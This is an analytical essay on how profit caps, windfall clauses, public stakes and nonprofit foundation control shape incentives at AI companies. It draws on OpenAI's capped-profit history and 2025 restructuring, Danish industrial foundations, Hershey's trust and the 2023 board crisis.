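The head of a company has less reason to chase dominance if nobody can keep most of the profit it would bring. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI had a somewhat similar rule. Its investors could receive only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to a nonprofit. Some proposals would have AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits, while others would give the public shares in the companies.

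### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and found that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to negotiate lower caps with later investors. Employees' returns were also capped.

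If an investor put in $10 million and the stake became worth $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. When OpenAI announced the plan, TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to generate $1 billion before the cap had any effect. Some critics already doubted that the rule would make OpenAI much different from other AI start-ups.

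If the investment is *I*, the cap is *k* times the investment and the stake is worth *V*, the investor receives the smaller of *V* and *kI*, and the nonprofit receives whatever is left:

| Value of the stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives | Who gets the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 | Investor |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | Investor |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | Nonprofit |
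| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | Nonprofit |

Whoever gets the next dollar of profit holds the residual claim. A cap passes that claim to somebody else once profits are high enough. Sam Altman described this arrangement to Congress in May 2023, saying that the nonprofit "retains all residual value for the benefit of humanity" (quoted in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, 2025).

In Alchian and Demsetz's theory, owners seek more profit because they can keep it. At OpenAI, profit above the cap went to a charity whose directors could not take it for themselves.

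### Flat at both ends

A capped investor's payoff is flat at the bottom because of limited liability and flat at the top because of the cap. In between, the investor gains a dollar for every dollar the stake gains.

The cap weakens the incentive to work. In the earlier example, an extra hour of monitoring cost the monitor 40 and added 100 to output. An owner below the cap would put in the hour, but one who had reached it would get nothing for it. This may not matter much if the cap is 100 times the investment, since anyone who reaches it is already very rich and the company has presumably done well.

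The effect on risk is more important. The figures below are invented and could be in billions of dollars. The investors can receive at most 100 in total.

| Choice | Average result | Average for capped investors | Average for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, safe plan: 10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Small company, gamble: 15% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Large company, safe plan: 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 0 |
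| Large company, gamble: 50% chance of 300, otherwise nothing | 150 | 50 | 100 |

While the company is small, the investors prefer the gamble with or without a cap. Once the company is worth 100, the cap makes them cautious, because they would share in the loss but not in the gain. The nonprofit has the opposite financial interest, because it gets nothing from the safe plan and an average of 100 from the gamble. If it cared only about money, it would be more reckless than the investors. OpenAI gave control to the nonprofit and relied on the nonprofit's duty to humanity to outweigh its financial interest.

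A cap also reduces what investors gain from winning a race. Suppose the first company to build a decisive technology earns 10,000 and the runner-up earns 60, and that skipping safety tests would raise a company's chance of coming first by ten percentage points. Skipping the tests is then worth an average of 994 to the investors without a cap, but only 4 with a cap of 100. A rival without a cap would still stand to gain 994, however, and might pressure the other companies to move as fast as it does.

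The same reasoning applies to an insider considering a bid for lasting dominance. In the earlier example, an insider with a fifth of a company worth 1,000 needed only a 13% chance of success if the company would become ten times as valuable. If a cap limited the insider's shares to twice their current value, the insider would need a 44% chance. A cap at a hundred times the current value would make no difference, because a tenfold gain would not reach it.

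A high profit cap changes very little until the company gets near it, and even then it limits only money. A founder who wants to command the most important company in the world can keep doing so after profits reach the cap, and someone who had taken over the courts could ignore it.

Investors can also profit from a company in ways that a cap on their stake doesn't cover. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, whose investment was not part of the round with the 100-fold cap, would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Microsoft sold products based on OpenAI's technology to its own customers, the profit would presumably not count towards any cap on its stake. The owners of the nursing homes similarly took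 money out as rent and fees.

### How the cap came off

The cap at first became tighter for new investors. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the figure was in "single digits now".

A low cap costs investors much more than a high one. Suppose an investment has a 10% chance of returning 50 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns five times the money, and a cap of 100 times makes no difference. With a cap of eight times, the average return falls to 80 cents on the dollar, and a sensible investor would refuse. Lower caps limit extreme profits more, but they are also more likely to drive investors away from a risky venture.

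In 2023 *The Economist* reported a rule change that would raise the first investors' cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would pass 200-fold after four years and 1,000-fold after thirteen. A stake below its cap would reach it only if the stake grew by more than 20% a year.

OpenAI said in a court filing, which the open letter quotes, that its profit interests were less familiar to investors than ordinary shares. In its latest funding rounds, investors had insisted on the right to escape some commitments, or get their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps and give everyone ordinary stock. Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes its explanation that the old structure made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not when there were many great AGI companies.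 OpenAI (2025) also told California's attorney general that it faced intense competition from companies focused on private gain. In September its chairman, Taylor (2025), said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the change would help it raise the capital its mission required.

The argument from competition is reasonable up to a point. If many companies share the market, each is less likely to earn the very large profits that the cap was meant to capture. But then a high cap would cost investors very little, and it is hard to see why they would make their investment conditional on removing it. They may have objected mainly to the low caps on later rounds or to the complexity, or they may have thought that one company could still win most of the market.

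Legal scholars, economists, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees signed the open letter. Among them were Oliver Hart and Lucian Bebchuk, whose work on prisons and controlling shareholders appeared earlier. The signatories warned that removing the cap might shift a massive amount of wealth from humanity to shareholders. They also argued that a competitive advantage was not enough to justify the change, because OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone, whether or not OpenAI built it first. In 2023 Altman had cited the caps as a safeguard that kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and the signatories asked what had changed by September 2024. They urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to demand OpenAI's own estimates of the value of profits above the cap.

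OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, with no cap on profit. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's new stake at about $130 billion and said that it would grow if the company reached a valuation milestone. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reported that Microsoft received a slightly larger stake.

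Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares what the nonprofit gave up with what it received. Before the restructuring, it reportedly had about 2% of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps. Afterwards, it had 26% of the equity and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

Leave the warrant aside for a moment, and let *C* be the total that the caps would have allowed everyone else to receive. If the company eventually pays out *V*, and *V* is well above *C*, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit *V* − *C*, and the new one gives it 0.26*V*. The old arrangement is worth more when

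*V* > *C*/0.74,

or about 1.35 times *C*. Suppose *C* is $2 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Total payout | Nonprofit's share before | Nonprofit's share now |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | about $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these figures, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI is an ordinary success, even a very large one, but loses trillions if OpenAI succeeds on the scale the cap was designed for. Nobody outside the company can work out how successful OpenAI would have to be before the nonprofit lost by the exchange, because OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of the old caps or the number of shares in the warrant.

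The warrant might make up some of the difference. If the share price rises ninefold in fifteen years, the nonprofit gets no extra shares, but if it rises tenfold, the nonprofit gets what OpenAI called significant additional equity. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that this would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution. That incentive is awkward because the nonprofit can halt the release of a dangerous model.

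### Who could have defended it

Investors and employees could pressure OpenAI, since it needed their money and work, but they stood to gain from removing the cap. Altman had no direct equity, so the cap cost him nothing personally, but he needed to raise money from people who disliked it.

The public as a whole had the best reason to keep the cap, but each person stood to gain very little from it. If the nonprofit divided the $4 billion from the earlier example among the world's eight billion people, each would get 50 cents. Most of them had never heard of the cap, and they had no vote on it.

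The nonprofit's directors had the power and a duty to defend the public's interest. To help protect their judgment, OpenAI allowed only directors without a financial stake to vote on payouts and other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This removed a reason to give the excess profits to investors, but it didn't give directors a reason to fight for them. A director who bargained hard for another trillion dollars for the public would receive none of it, and might have to explain to the staff why a funding round had collapsed.

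That left the attorneys general, who could have gone to court on the public's behalf. They obtained 20 concessions, mostly about safety and control, but the cap was not among them. This may have been sensible, because a right to all profits above the cap is worth nothing if the company runs out of money first, and an official who insisted on that right could be blamed for the company's failure.

So nobody who could defend the cap expected to gain much from defending it. An outside organisation with a legal right to the excess, such as a public pension fund, would have defended the cap more stubbornly. It would have behaved like Alchian and Demsetz's owner, at least where money was concerned.

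### Earlier limits on dividends

Governments have limited shareholders' profits for centuries. The East India Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and its shareholders soon voted themselves a dividend of 12.5%. Parliament capped the dividend at 10% in 1767. From 1769 it let the company raise the dividend to as much as 12.5%, by no more than one percentage point a year. In 1773, when the company needed a government loan of £1.4 million, Parliament cut the limit to 6% until the company repaid it.

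These limits protected the company's solvency and the Treasury's claims on it, but did little for the people it ruled. Millions died in the Bengal famine of 1769–70, while the dividend limit was in force. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that the company had nevertheless collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. The dividend limit also did not restrict the private fortunes that company officials made from trade and gifts.

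In 1833 Parliament ended the company's trade but left it to govern India. It replaced the cap on dividends with a fixed dividend of 10.5% on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, charged to Indian revenues. The shareholders received the same amount however well or badly the company governed, which made them more like bondholders, though they could still elect directors. They no longer had a financial reason to extract more money from India, or much reason to monitor the people who governed it. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after the great rebellion, but the shareholders collected their dividend until 1874.

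A limit on profit can also distort how a company spends its money. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed this in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), a model of utilities whose regulators limit profit to a percentage of the capital invested. If capital costs the firm a rate *r* and the regulator allows it to earn a higher rate *s*, a firm at the limit makes an extra profit of

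(*s* − *r*)*K*,

where *K* is the amount of capital. For example, with *s* at 8% and *r* at 6%, a utility with $1 billion of plant makes $20 million more than its capital costs, and one with $1.5 billion makes $30 million more. The utility therefore has a reason to build expensive plant even where hiring more workers would be cheaper. Later studies of American electricity companies disagreed about whether they really did this.

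OpenAI's cap also depended on the amount invested. If the cap was 100 times the investment, another $10 million from investors would raise the most they could receive by $1 billion. An investor close to the cap would therefore gain more by investing more than by helping to run the company well, unless the cap on the new money was much lower. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, which allowed it to set a lower cap on new money.

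Britain created a looser limit in 2005 for community interest companies, a legal form for businesses with a social purpose. These companities can pay out no more than 35% of their distributable profits as dividends, and a rule called the asset lock keeps the rest for the community. Owners therefore still gain as profit grows, by up to 35 pence for each extra pound. A second limit, on the dividend for each share, was putting investors off, so the government loosened it in 2010 and abolished it in 2014. The 35% limit remains, and a public regulator enforces it.

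### Promising away a windfall

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a limit for AI companies in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would promise, before anyone knew who would win, to give away part of any extremely large profits. The clause would measure those profits against the output of the whole world economy, and the share given away would rise with them. A schedule might look like this:

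| Part of the year's profit, compared with world output | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | None |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If the world produced $100 trillion a year and a company made $5 trillion in profit, the company would give away 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $4 trillion, or $809 billion in total. It would keep 80 cents of the next dollar. Sharing profit this way preserves more of the incentive to work than a cap does, but also more of the incentive to win at any cost.

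Such a promise would cost companies almost nothing now, since even the most profitable earn only a little over $100 billion a year, and it might win them some goodwill. A company earning $5 trillion a year, however, would save $809 billion in a single year by escaping the promise, and could afford many lawyers and lobbyists. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause to be a binding contract for this reason. But Altman also told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped OpenAI's profits, and those commitments lasted only six years.

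### A public stake

A company can take back a promise more easily than shares, because somebody else already owns the shares. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation in March. Altman wanted other leading AI developers to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents an annual dividend from the state's oil wealth. None had indicated that it would join. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The fund was still only an idea when Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggested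 that the companies might want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

Canada has gone further with a smaller company, the AI developer Cohere. In October 2026 it announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in the company. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that the investment gave the public an ownership stake.

One objection to the American plan is that the government also regulates these companies. Axios noted that a stake would give it a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a delay cost shareholders $10 billion, a 5% stake would lose $500 million. But the federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, so it has a larger claim on a profitable AI company than the stake would give it. The stake would add to this existing conflict of interest, and would matter most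 while the company was valuable but not yet making taxable profits. The government could also tax the companies instead of taking a stake, as the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston urged in a post on X that Axios quoted.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). The public would get half of each of the largest companies through a fund. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

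The two plans also differ over control. Forkast reported that OpenAI's proposal resembled the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it described as passive and non-voting. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes an independent commission that would use the public's votes to block harmful decisions. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* that Altman met Sanders in June and supported the idea of public equity, but not the 50% share that Sanders wanted so that the public would have decision-making power.

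### Would millions of owners monitor anyone?

If about 340 million Americans shared 5% of OpenAI, each would have a stake worth roughly $125. If one of them spent a year studying the company and found a way to make it worth $1 billion more, that person would gain 15 cents. Even if the public owned 50%, the gain would be about $1.50, which is too little for anyone to do the work.

Small owners therefore need someone to monitor on their behalf. Nobody has that job under a passive stake. Sanders's plan would give it to the commission, but the public would then need to know whether the commission was doing it properly. Its members would not keep the profit, so they could be slack. They could also abuse their position, since a government that wanted to control AI for its own purposes would be tempted to use the commission's half of the votes in every leading AI company. Making the commission independent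 reduces this danger, but it also makes a lazy commission harder to remove.

Voters can monitor a dividend well. When Alaska's governor cut the annual dividend roughly in half in 2016, residents noticed at once, and a state senator and two former legislators sued the state. They lost, but the dividend has been one of the main issues in Alaskan politics ever since. Americans with an AI dividend would probably watch it just as closely. If the government delayed a dangerous model and the payment fell from $1,000 to $900, they would notice the missing $100, but few would ever hear about a safety test that a company had skipped.

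## Companies owned or controlled by a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no owners, whereas a public fund has millions, each with too small a stake to watch over it. When a nonprofit controls a company, the nonprofit's directors are supposed to monitor the company's managers, but no shareholder can monitor the directors, so Alchian and Demsetz would expect them to be slack. Northern Europe has had such companies for more than a century, and researchers have studied the Danish ones closely.

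### Danish foundations

An ageing founder in Denmark may give a controlling stake in their company to a nonprofit foundation instead of selling it or leaving it to their family. The gift is irrevocable. The foundation's directors usually choose their own successors, and nobody outside can vote them out or buy enough shares to replace them. A government regulator can remove them for gross violations of the law, but not for running the company badly.

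Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that these directors earned an average of about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies received, and that their pay didn't depend on profit. Their average age was 64, so few can have hoped to impress a future employer, and Fama's theory of careers doesn't explain why they would work hard.

Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. On average, these companies have been about as profitable as others.

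The comparison may make foundation-owned companies look better than they are. Foreign buyers often take over very profitable Danish companies, which then disappear from the stock exchange and from the data, whereas foundations usually refuse to sell. Foundation-owned companies also find it harder to raise money, so they may take on only their best projects. Suppose a company can earn 20% on one project and 10% on another of the same size, and capital costs 8%. If the company skips the second project, its average return rises from 15% to 20%, but it gives up a profit. The results also differed by size, with small foundation-owned companies tending to do worse than other companies and large ones better.

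Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared their survival with that of about 50,000 others. They estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond the age of 40, against 10% of the rest.

Much of this gap may come from the way foundations acquire companies. A founder might typically set up the foundation about 30 years after starting the business. Suppose 100 companies start in the same year, 30 of them survive for 30 years, and the founders then give the ten healthiest to foundations. All ten foundation-owned companies have survived for 30 years, but foundation ownership played no part in their survival.

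Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked only at companies that had survived 30 years. By the age of 60, about 30% of those owned by foundations had gone, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't remove the problem, because founders probably choose a foundation when they already expect the company to last. The researchers acknowledged this and said they could not tell how much of the difference the foundations had caused. They also counted a company as gone if another company absorbed it, so a foundation that never sells will do well on this measure even when selling would have been wise.

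After adjusting for size and other differences, Thomsen and colleagues found that profitable foundation-owned companies lost about seven fewer managers a year per 100 companies than other profitable companies did. After a loss-making year, they lost about two more than others. So the foundations seem to have left managers alone while the company made money and acted when it didn't, which we wouldn't expect from slack owners. However, the data don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, and among larger companies the stronger reaction to losses could have been due to chance.

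### Keeping a distance from the company

Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) compares foundations to find out what makes some better monitors than others. It uses the term "managerial distance" for how far a foundation has an identity separate from its company's. With no distance, the same people sit on both boards and meet in the same office, and the foundation exists mainly on paper. A foundation with a lot of distance has its own directors and offices, and perhaps several companies to compare.

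In the 2018 version they scored the foundations behind 110 companies. A foundation got a point for each of these:

- having no more than two of the company's directors on its own board
- sharing ownership of the company with outside investors
- owning more than one company
- having a different address from the company
- having a general charitable purpose

If the outside investors' shares traded on the stock exchange, the company's performance was also visible to everyone in the share price.

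Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average was 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and those that shared more earned 3.8%. Returns were highest when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board, rather than when none did. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that such a foundation is independent but still knows what is going on. Alchian and Demsetz gave their monitor the right to observe the work for much the same reason.

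Success might also create distance, because a prosperous company can more easily list its shares or pay for a second office. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this using 1998 records for 84 of the companies. Companies with high scores in 1998 had higher profits in 2003–2008, but high profits in 1998 weren't followed by higher scores. This makes it more likely that distance increases profits. But foundations rarely changed their arrangements, so the study mostly compares different companies, which may differ in ways that nobody measured. Hansmann and Thomsen thought the gap between 3.8% and 6.4% was too large for board structure alone to explain.

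They also theorized that directors who inherit a famous founder's company may come to see themselves as the founder's heirs and look after it as if they owned it. Danish savings banks had no such founder. A 1988 law let them become listed companies controlled by foundations, and required more than half of a foundation's directors to also sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009, and some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011. The banks' failures fit both the theory about founders and the theory about distance, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

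All of these results concern profit. Hansmann and Thomsen designed their score to identify foundations whose directors think like owners, and such directors may also be tempted to save money at outsiders' expense. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen argues more optimistically that foundation ownership can improve a company's environmental and social record, though only with exceptional leadership and robust governance.

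### The sale that Hershey's trustees abandoned

The best-known American case seems to point the other way. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left control of his company to a charitable trust that supports a boarding school for poor children. When Klick and Sitkoff studied the trust in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), it owned roughly 30% of the Hershey Company's shares and, through dual-class stock, more than 75% of the votes.

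In July 2002 the trustees announced that they planned to sell the controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because he thought it would harm the local community. He obtained a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65.

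Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which estimates how much of a change in price is due to a particular piece of news. If *R* is the share's actual return and *M* the market's return over the same period, the abnormal return is

*R* − (α + β*M*),

where α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. The announcement brought an abnormal return of over 25%, and the cancellation one of nearly −12%. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that stopping the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and put the cost to the trust at roughly $850 million.

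They interpreted the jump in the share price as a measure of how badly the trust had been monitoring the company. While the trustees held control and did little with it, the managers didn't have to fear a takeover. The trust's dependence on chocolate could also make the managers too cautious. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about swings in cocoa prices that he rationed chocolate and built silos to store beans instead of building factories to meet the booming demand.

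This is one event at one company, and investors may have had other reasons to welcome a sale. A buyer can save money by merging two businesses even if both are well run. Some of the savings may also come at the expense of other people. If a buyer could gain $1 billion by closing local factories, and the workers and the town would lose $600 million, the share price would reflect the gain but not the loss. Hansmann and Thomsen object that Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the wider market over the four years around the announcement. But a company can outperform its rivals and still be worth more to another owner.

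The attorney general's job was to protect the children the trust was set up to help, and their school would have been safer if its money hadn't depended so heavily on one company. But the townspeople who wanted to keep that company were voters. Klick and Sitkoff argue that elected attorneys general usually gain little from supervising charities, so they tend to neglect the work. This one did intervene, but largely for the benefit of people other than the children.

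### Four days in November 2023

A harder test of nonprofit control came at OpenAI on November 17, 2023, when four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Three of the four were outsiders with no equity. OpenAI's rules allowed the dismissal, and no investor could outvote the directors.

Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to go through if the company fell apart. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, as Stokel-Walker recounts, and the directors gave in within days.

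Share ownership helps to explain who won. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of stock stood to lose the whole sum if the directors held out. The outside directors had no equity to lose, so nobody could win them over with the prospect of a higher share price, but they also had no money of their own to keep the staff or replace the investors.

The shares don't fully explain the employees' support for Altman. Employees may also have admired him, wanted to stay with their colleagues, or objected to a dismissal that the directors barely explained. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the employees' letter.

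It is also unclear whether an owner would have done better. If one person had owned all of OpenAI and dismissed Altman, and the staff had made the same threat to leave, the owner would have stood to lose most of $86 billion and might have given in even sooner. But an owner with that much to lose might have asked for the staff's views first, and might never have dismissed him. The directors lost because the staff could leave together and take most of the company's value with them, which would be a problem for any monitor.

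The later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, so we can't tell from the episode whether directors without a stake would stop a dangerous release. It does show that the directors' legal power to dismiss the chief executive was not enough when staff and investors united against them. Some staff might have supported the directors in a dispute over safety, but the staff's shares would still have been at risk.

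### What the OpenAI Foundation controls now

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the profit cap. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the ordinary equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%.

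The Foundation's percentage falls when OpenAI issues shares to other investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported that the company was still trying to raise about $20 billion in October 2026. If investors put in that much at March's valuation of roughly $852 billion, a 26% stake would shrink to about 25.4%. News reports in November 2026 still gave the stake as 26%, but that was the figure when the restructuring closed.

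Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's power to appoint the Group's directors, because that power comes from a special Class N share. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire equity stake and still control the board. It would then have control rights but no residual claim, much like Anthropic's trust.

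Selling would weaken its control in one way, however. Two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can remove a director of the Group, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares help it to protect the directors it supports. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation holds a fraction *f* of them, the other shareholders need this fraction of their own votes to remove a director against its wishes:

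(2/3) / (1 − *f*).

| Foundation's share of the equity | Share of the other votes needed |
|---|---|
| Over 33.3% | Impossible |
| 26% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 74% |
| None | 67% |

The other shareholders could remove a director they disliked, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the Foundation's written approval before the Group changes its mission, sells the company or issues other stock with the right to vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions. Most of the Group's directors must be independent of its management, but the Group's board decides who counts as independent.

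The most important conditions concern safety and security, on which the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the Group's board but may attend its meetings as an observer. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, describing much the same terms.

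This gives the Foundation a clearer right to say no than Anthropic's trustees have, but the committee has to use it. Stokel-Walker explains that a group of OpenAI's staff first assesses a model's risks, and Altman or somebody he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee would have to learn enough about the model to overrule that decision. Not for Private Gain doubted that part-time directors could do this at a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. It also pointed out that OpenAI hasn't published the September 2024 document that apparently sets out the committee's powers.

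### Directors who monitor themselves

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the Group's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doesn't sit on the Group's board. If nobody else has joined or left, seven of the nine directors serve on both boards.

Seven of the OpenAI Group's directors form a majority on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they vote on themselves when the Foundation decides whether to keep the Group's directors. In Hansmann and Thomsen's data, the best-performing companies shared only one or two directors with their foundation. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to that of the Danish savings banks.

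Having the same directors on both boards has some advantages. They hear about problems as soon as the company does, and two boards can't give the managers conflicting orders. OpenAI said it did this to avoid "fragmented governance". But the directors also hear the business case for every release, and have often already supported the release at the Group before they consider it for the Foundation.

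Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the agreement with California protected the nonprofit's purpose better than OpenAI's earlier proposals had. But she worried about the overlapping directors, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Transformer's account of the restructuring more bluntly described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

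The attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe to each. In California's version, the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It can help honest directors notice a conflict of interest, but it can't give them a reason to vote against a plan they have just approved in another meeting. Kolter and Christiano don't have this conflict, but they can't outvote the other seven directors.

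### What the Foundation gains from growth

The OpenAI Foundation's holding in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion was equity, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares.

OpenAI presents this stake as an advantage. Taylor wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more money the Foundation will have for its charitable work, which will start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI. Alchian and Demsetz's theory offers some support for this. If better monitoring raised OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would gain about $1.4 billion. With its old 2% stake, it would have gained far less unless profits had passed the cap.

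The directors, however, can't keep any of the $1.4 billion. A director who spends a weekend reading safety reports gets the same pay as one who doesn't. The stake gives them a reason to work only if they care about the Foundation's wealth almost as if it were their own. The Danish evidence suggests that foundation directors can come to feel this way, but mostly where they keep some distance from the company.

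A less favorable interpretation is that the stake makes the Foundation one more shareholder that profits from growth. If delaying a release cost shareholders $10 billion, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion. Its directors might see this as $2.6 billion less for curing diseases and believe that approving the release was the right thing to do.

Let *L* again be the shareholders' loss from the delay, *H* the harm it would prevent, and *f* the Foundation's share of the company. Suppose the directors care only about the public, and believe that each dollar the Foundation gives away does *v* dollars' worth of good. They delay if

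*H* > *vfL*.

For a delay that costs shareholders $10 billion:

| Good that directors expect from $1 of grants | Harm needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|
| $1 | $2.6 billion |
| $4 | $10.4 billion |
| $10 | $26 billion |

Someone who compared only the harm with the shareholders' loss would delay if the harm exceeded $10 billion. Directors would be more cautious than this if they had modest hopes for their grants, and less cautious if they had high hopes. If they overestimate what their grants will achieve, they will take too many risks with the public's safety for reasons they believe are charitable.

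The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, and not shareholders' financial interests, ought to prevent this, because the Foundation is a shareholder. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could argue that paying for medical research serves it. It would be hard to prove afterwards whether the mission or the Foundation's financial interest had persuaded them.

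The rights to further shares make the conflict worse, because they pay out only if the share price rises tenfold. Suppose a safe strategy would raise the price eightfold, and a risky one has an even chance of raising it sixteenfold or making the shares worthless. The average result is the same, but the rights pay nothing under the safe strategy, so they give the Foundation a reason to prefer the risky one.

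The Foundation could remove most of this temptation by gradually selling its shares. It also has the same reason to sell that Hershey's trustees had, which is that a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company could lose most of it in a single bad year. A sale would also raise money for grants. In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, whereas a charity that gave away 5% of $167 billion a year would spend over $8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation received its present stake only in October 2025, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in such quantities.

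But selling would remove the Foundation's financial reason to keep the company well run, and make it easier for the other shareholders to dismiss directors the Foundation supported. Selling would make sense if the main danger is a board that wants growth too much, but not if it is a board that doesn't pay attention. The Foundation could keep enough shares to protect its directors and sell the rest, but it would have to decide how many to keep.

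### Who can take the Foundation to court

The attorneys general are the main people who can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties or favour the business. Under California's agreement, the Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the mission, a change of control or a reduction in the rights of its Class N share. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the Foundation's expense.

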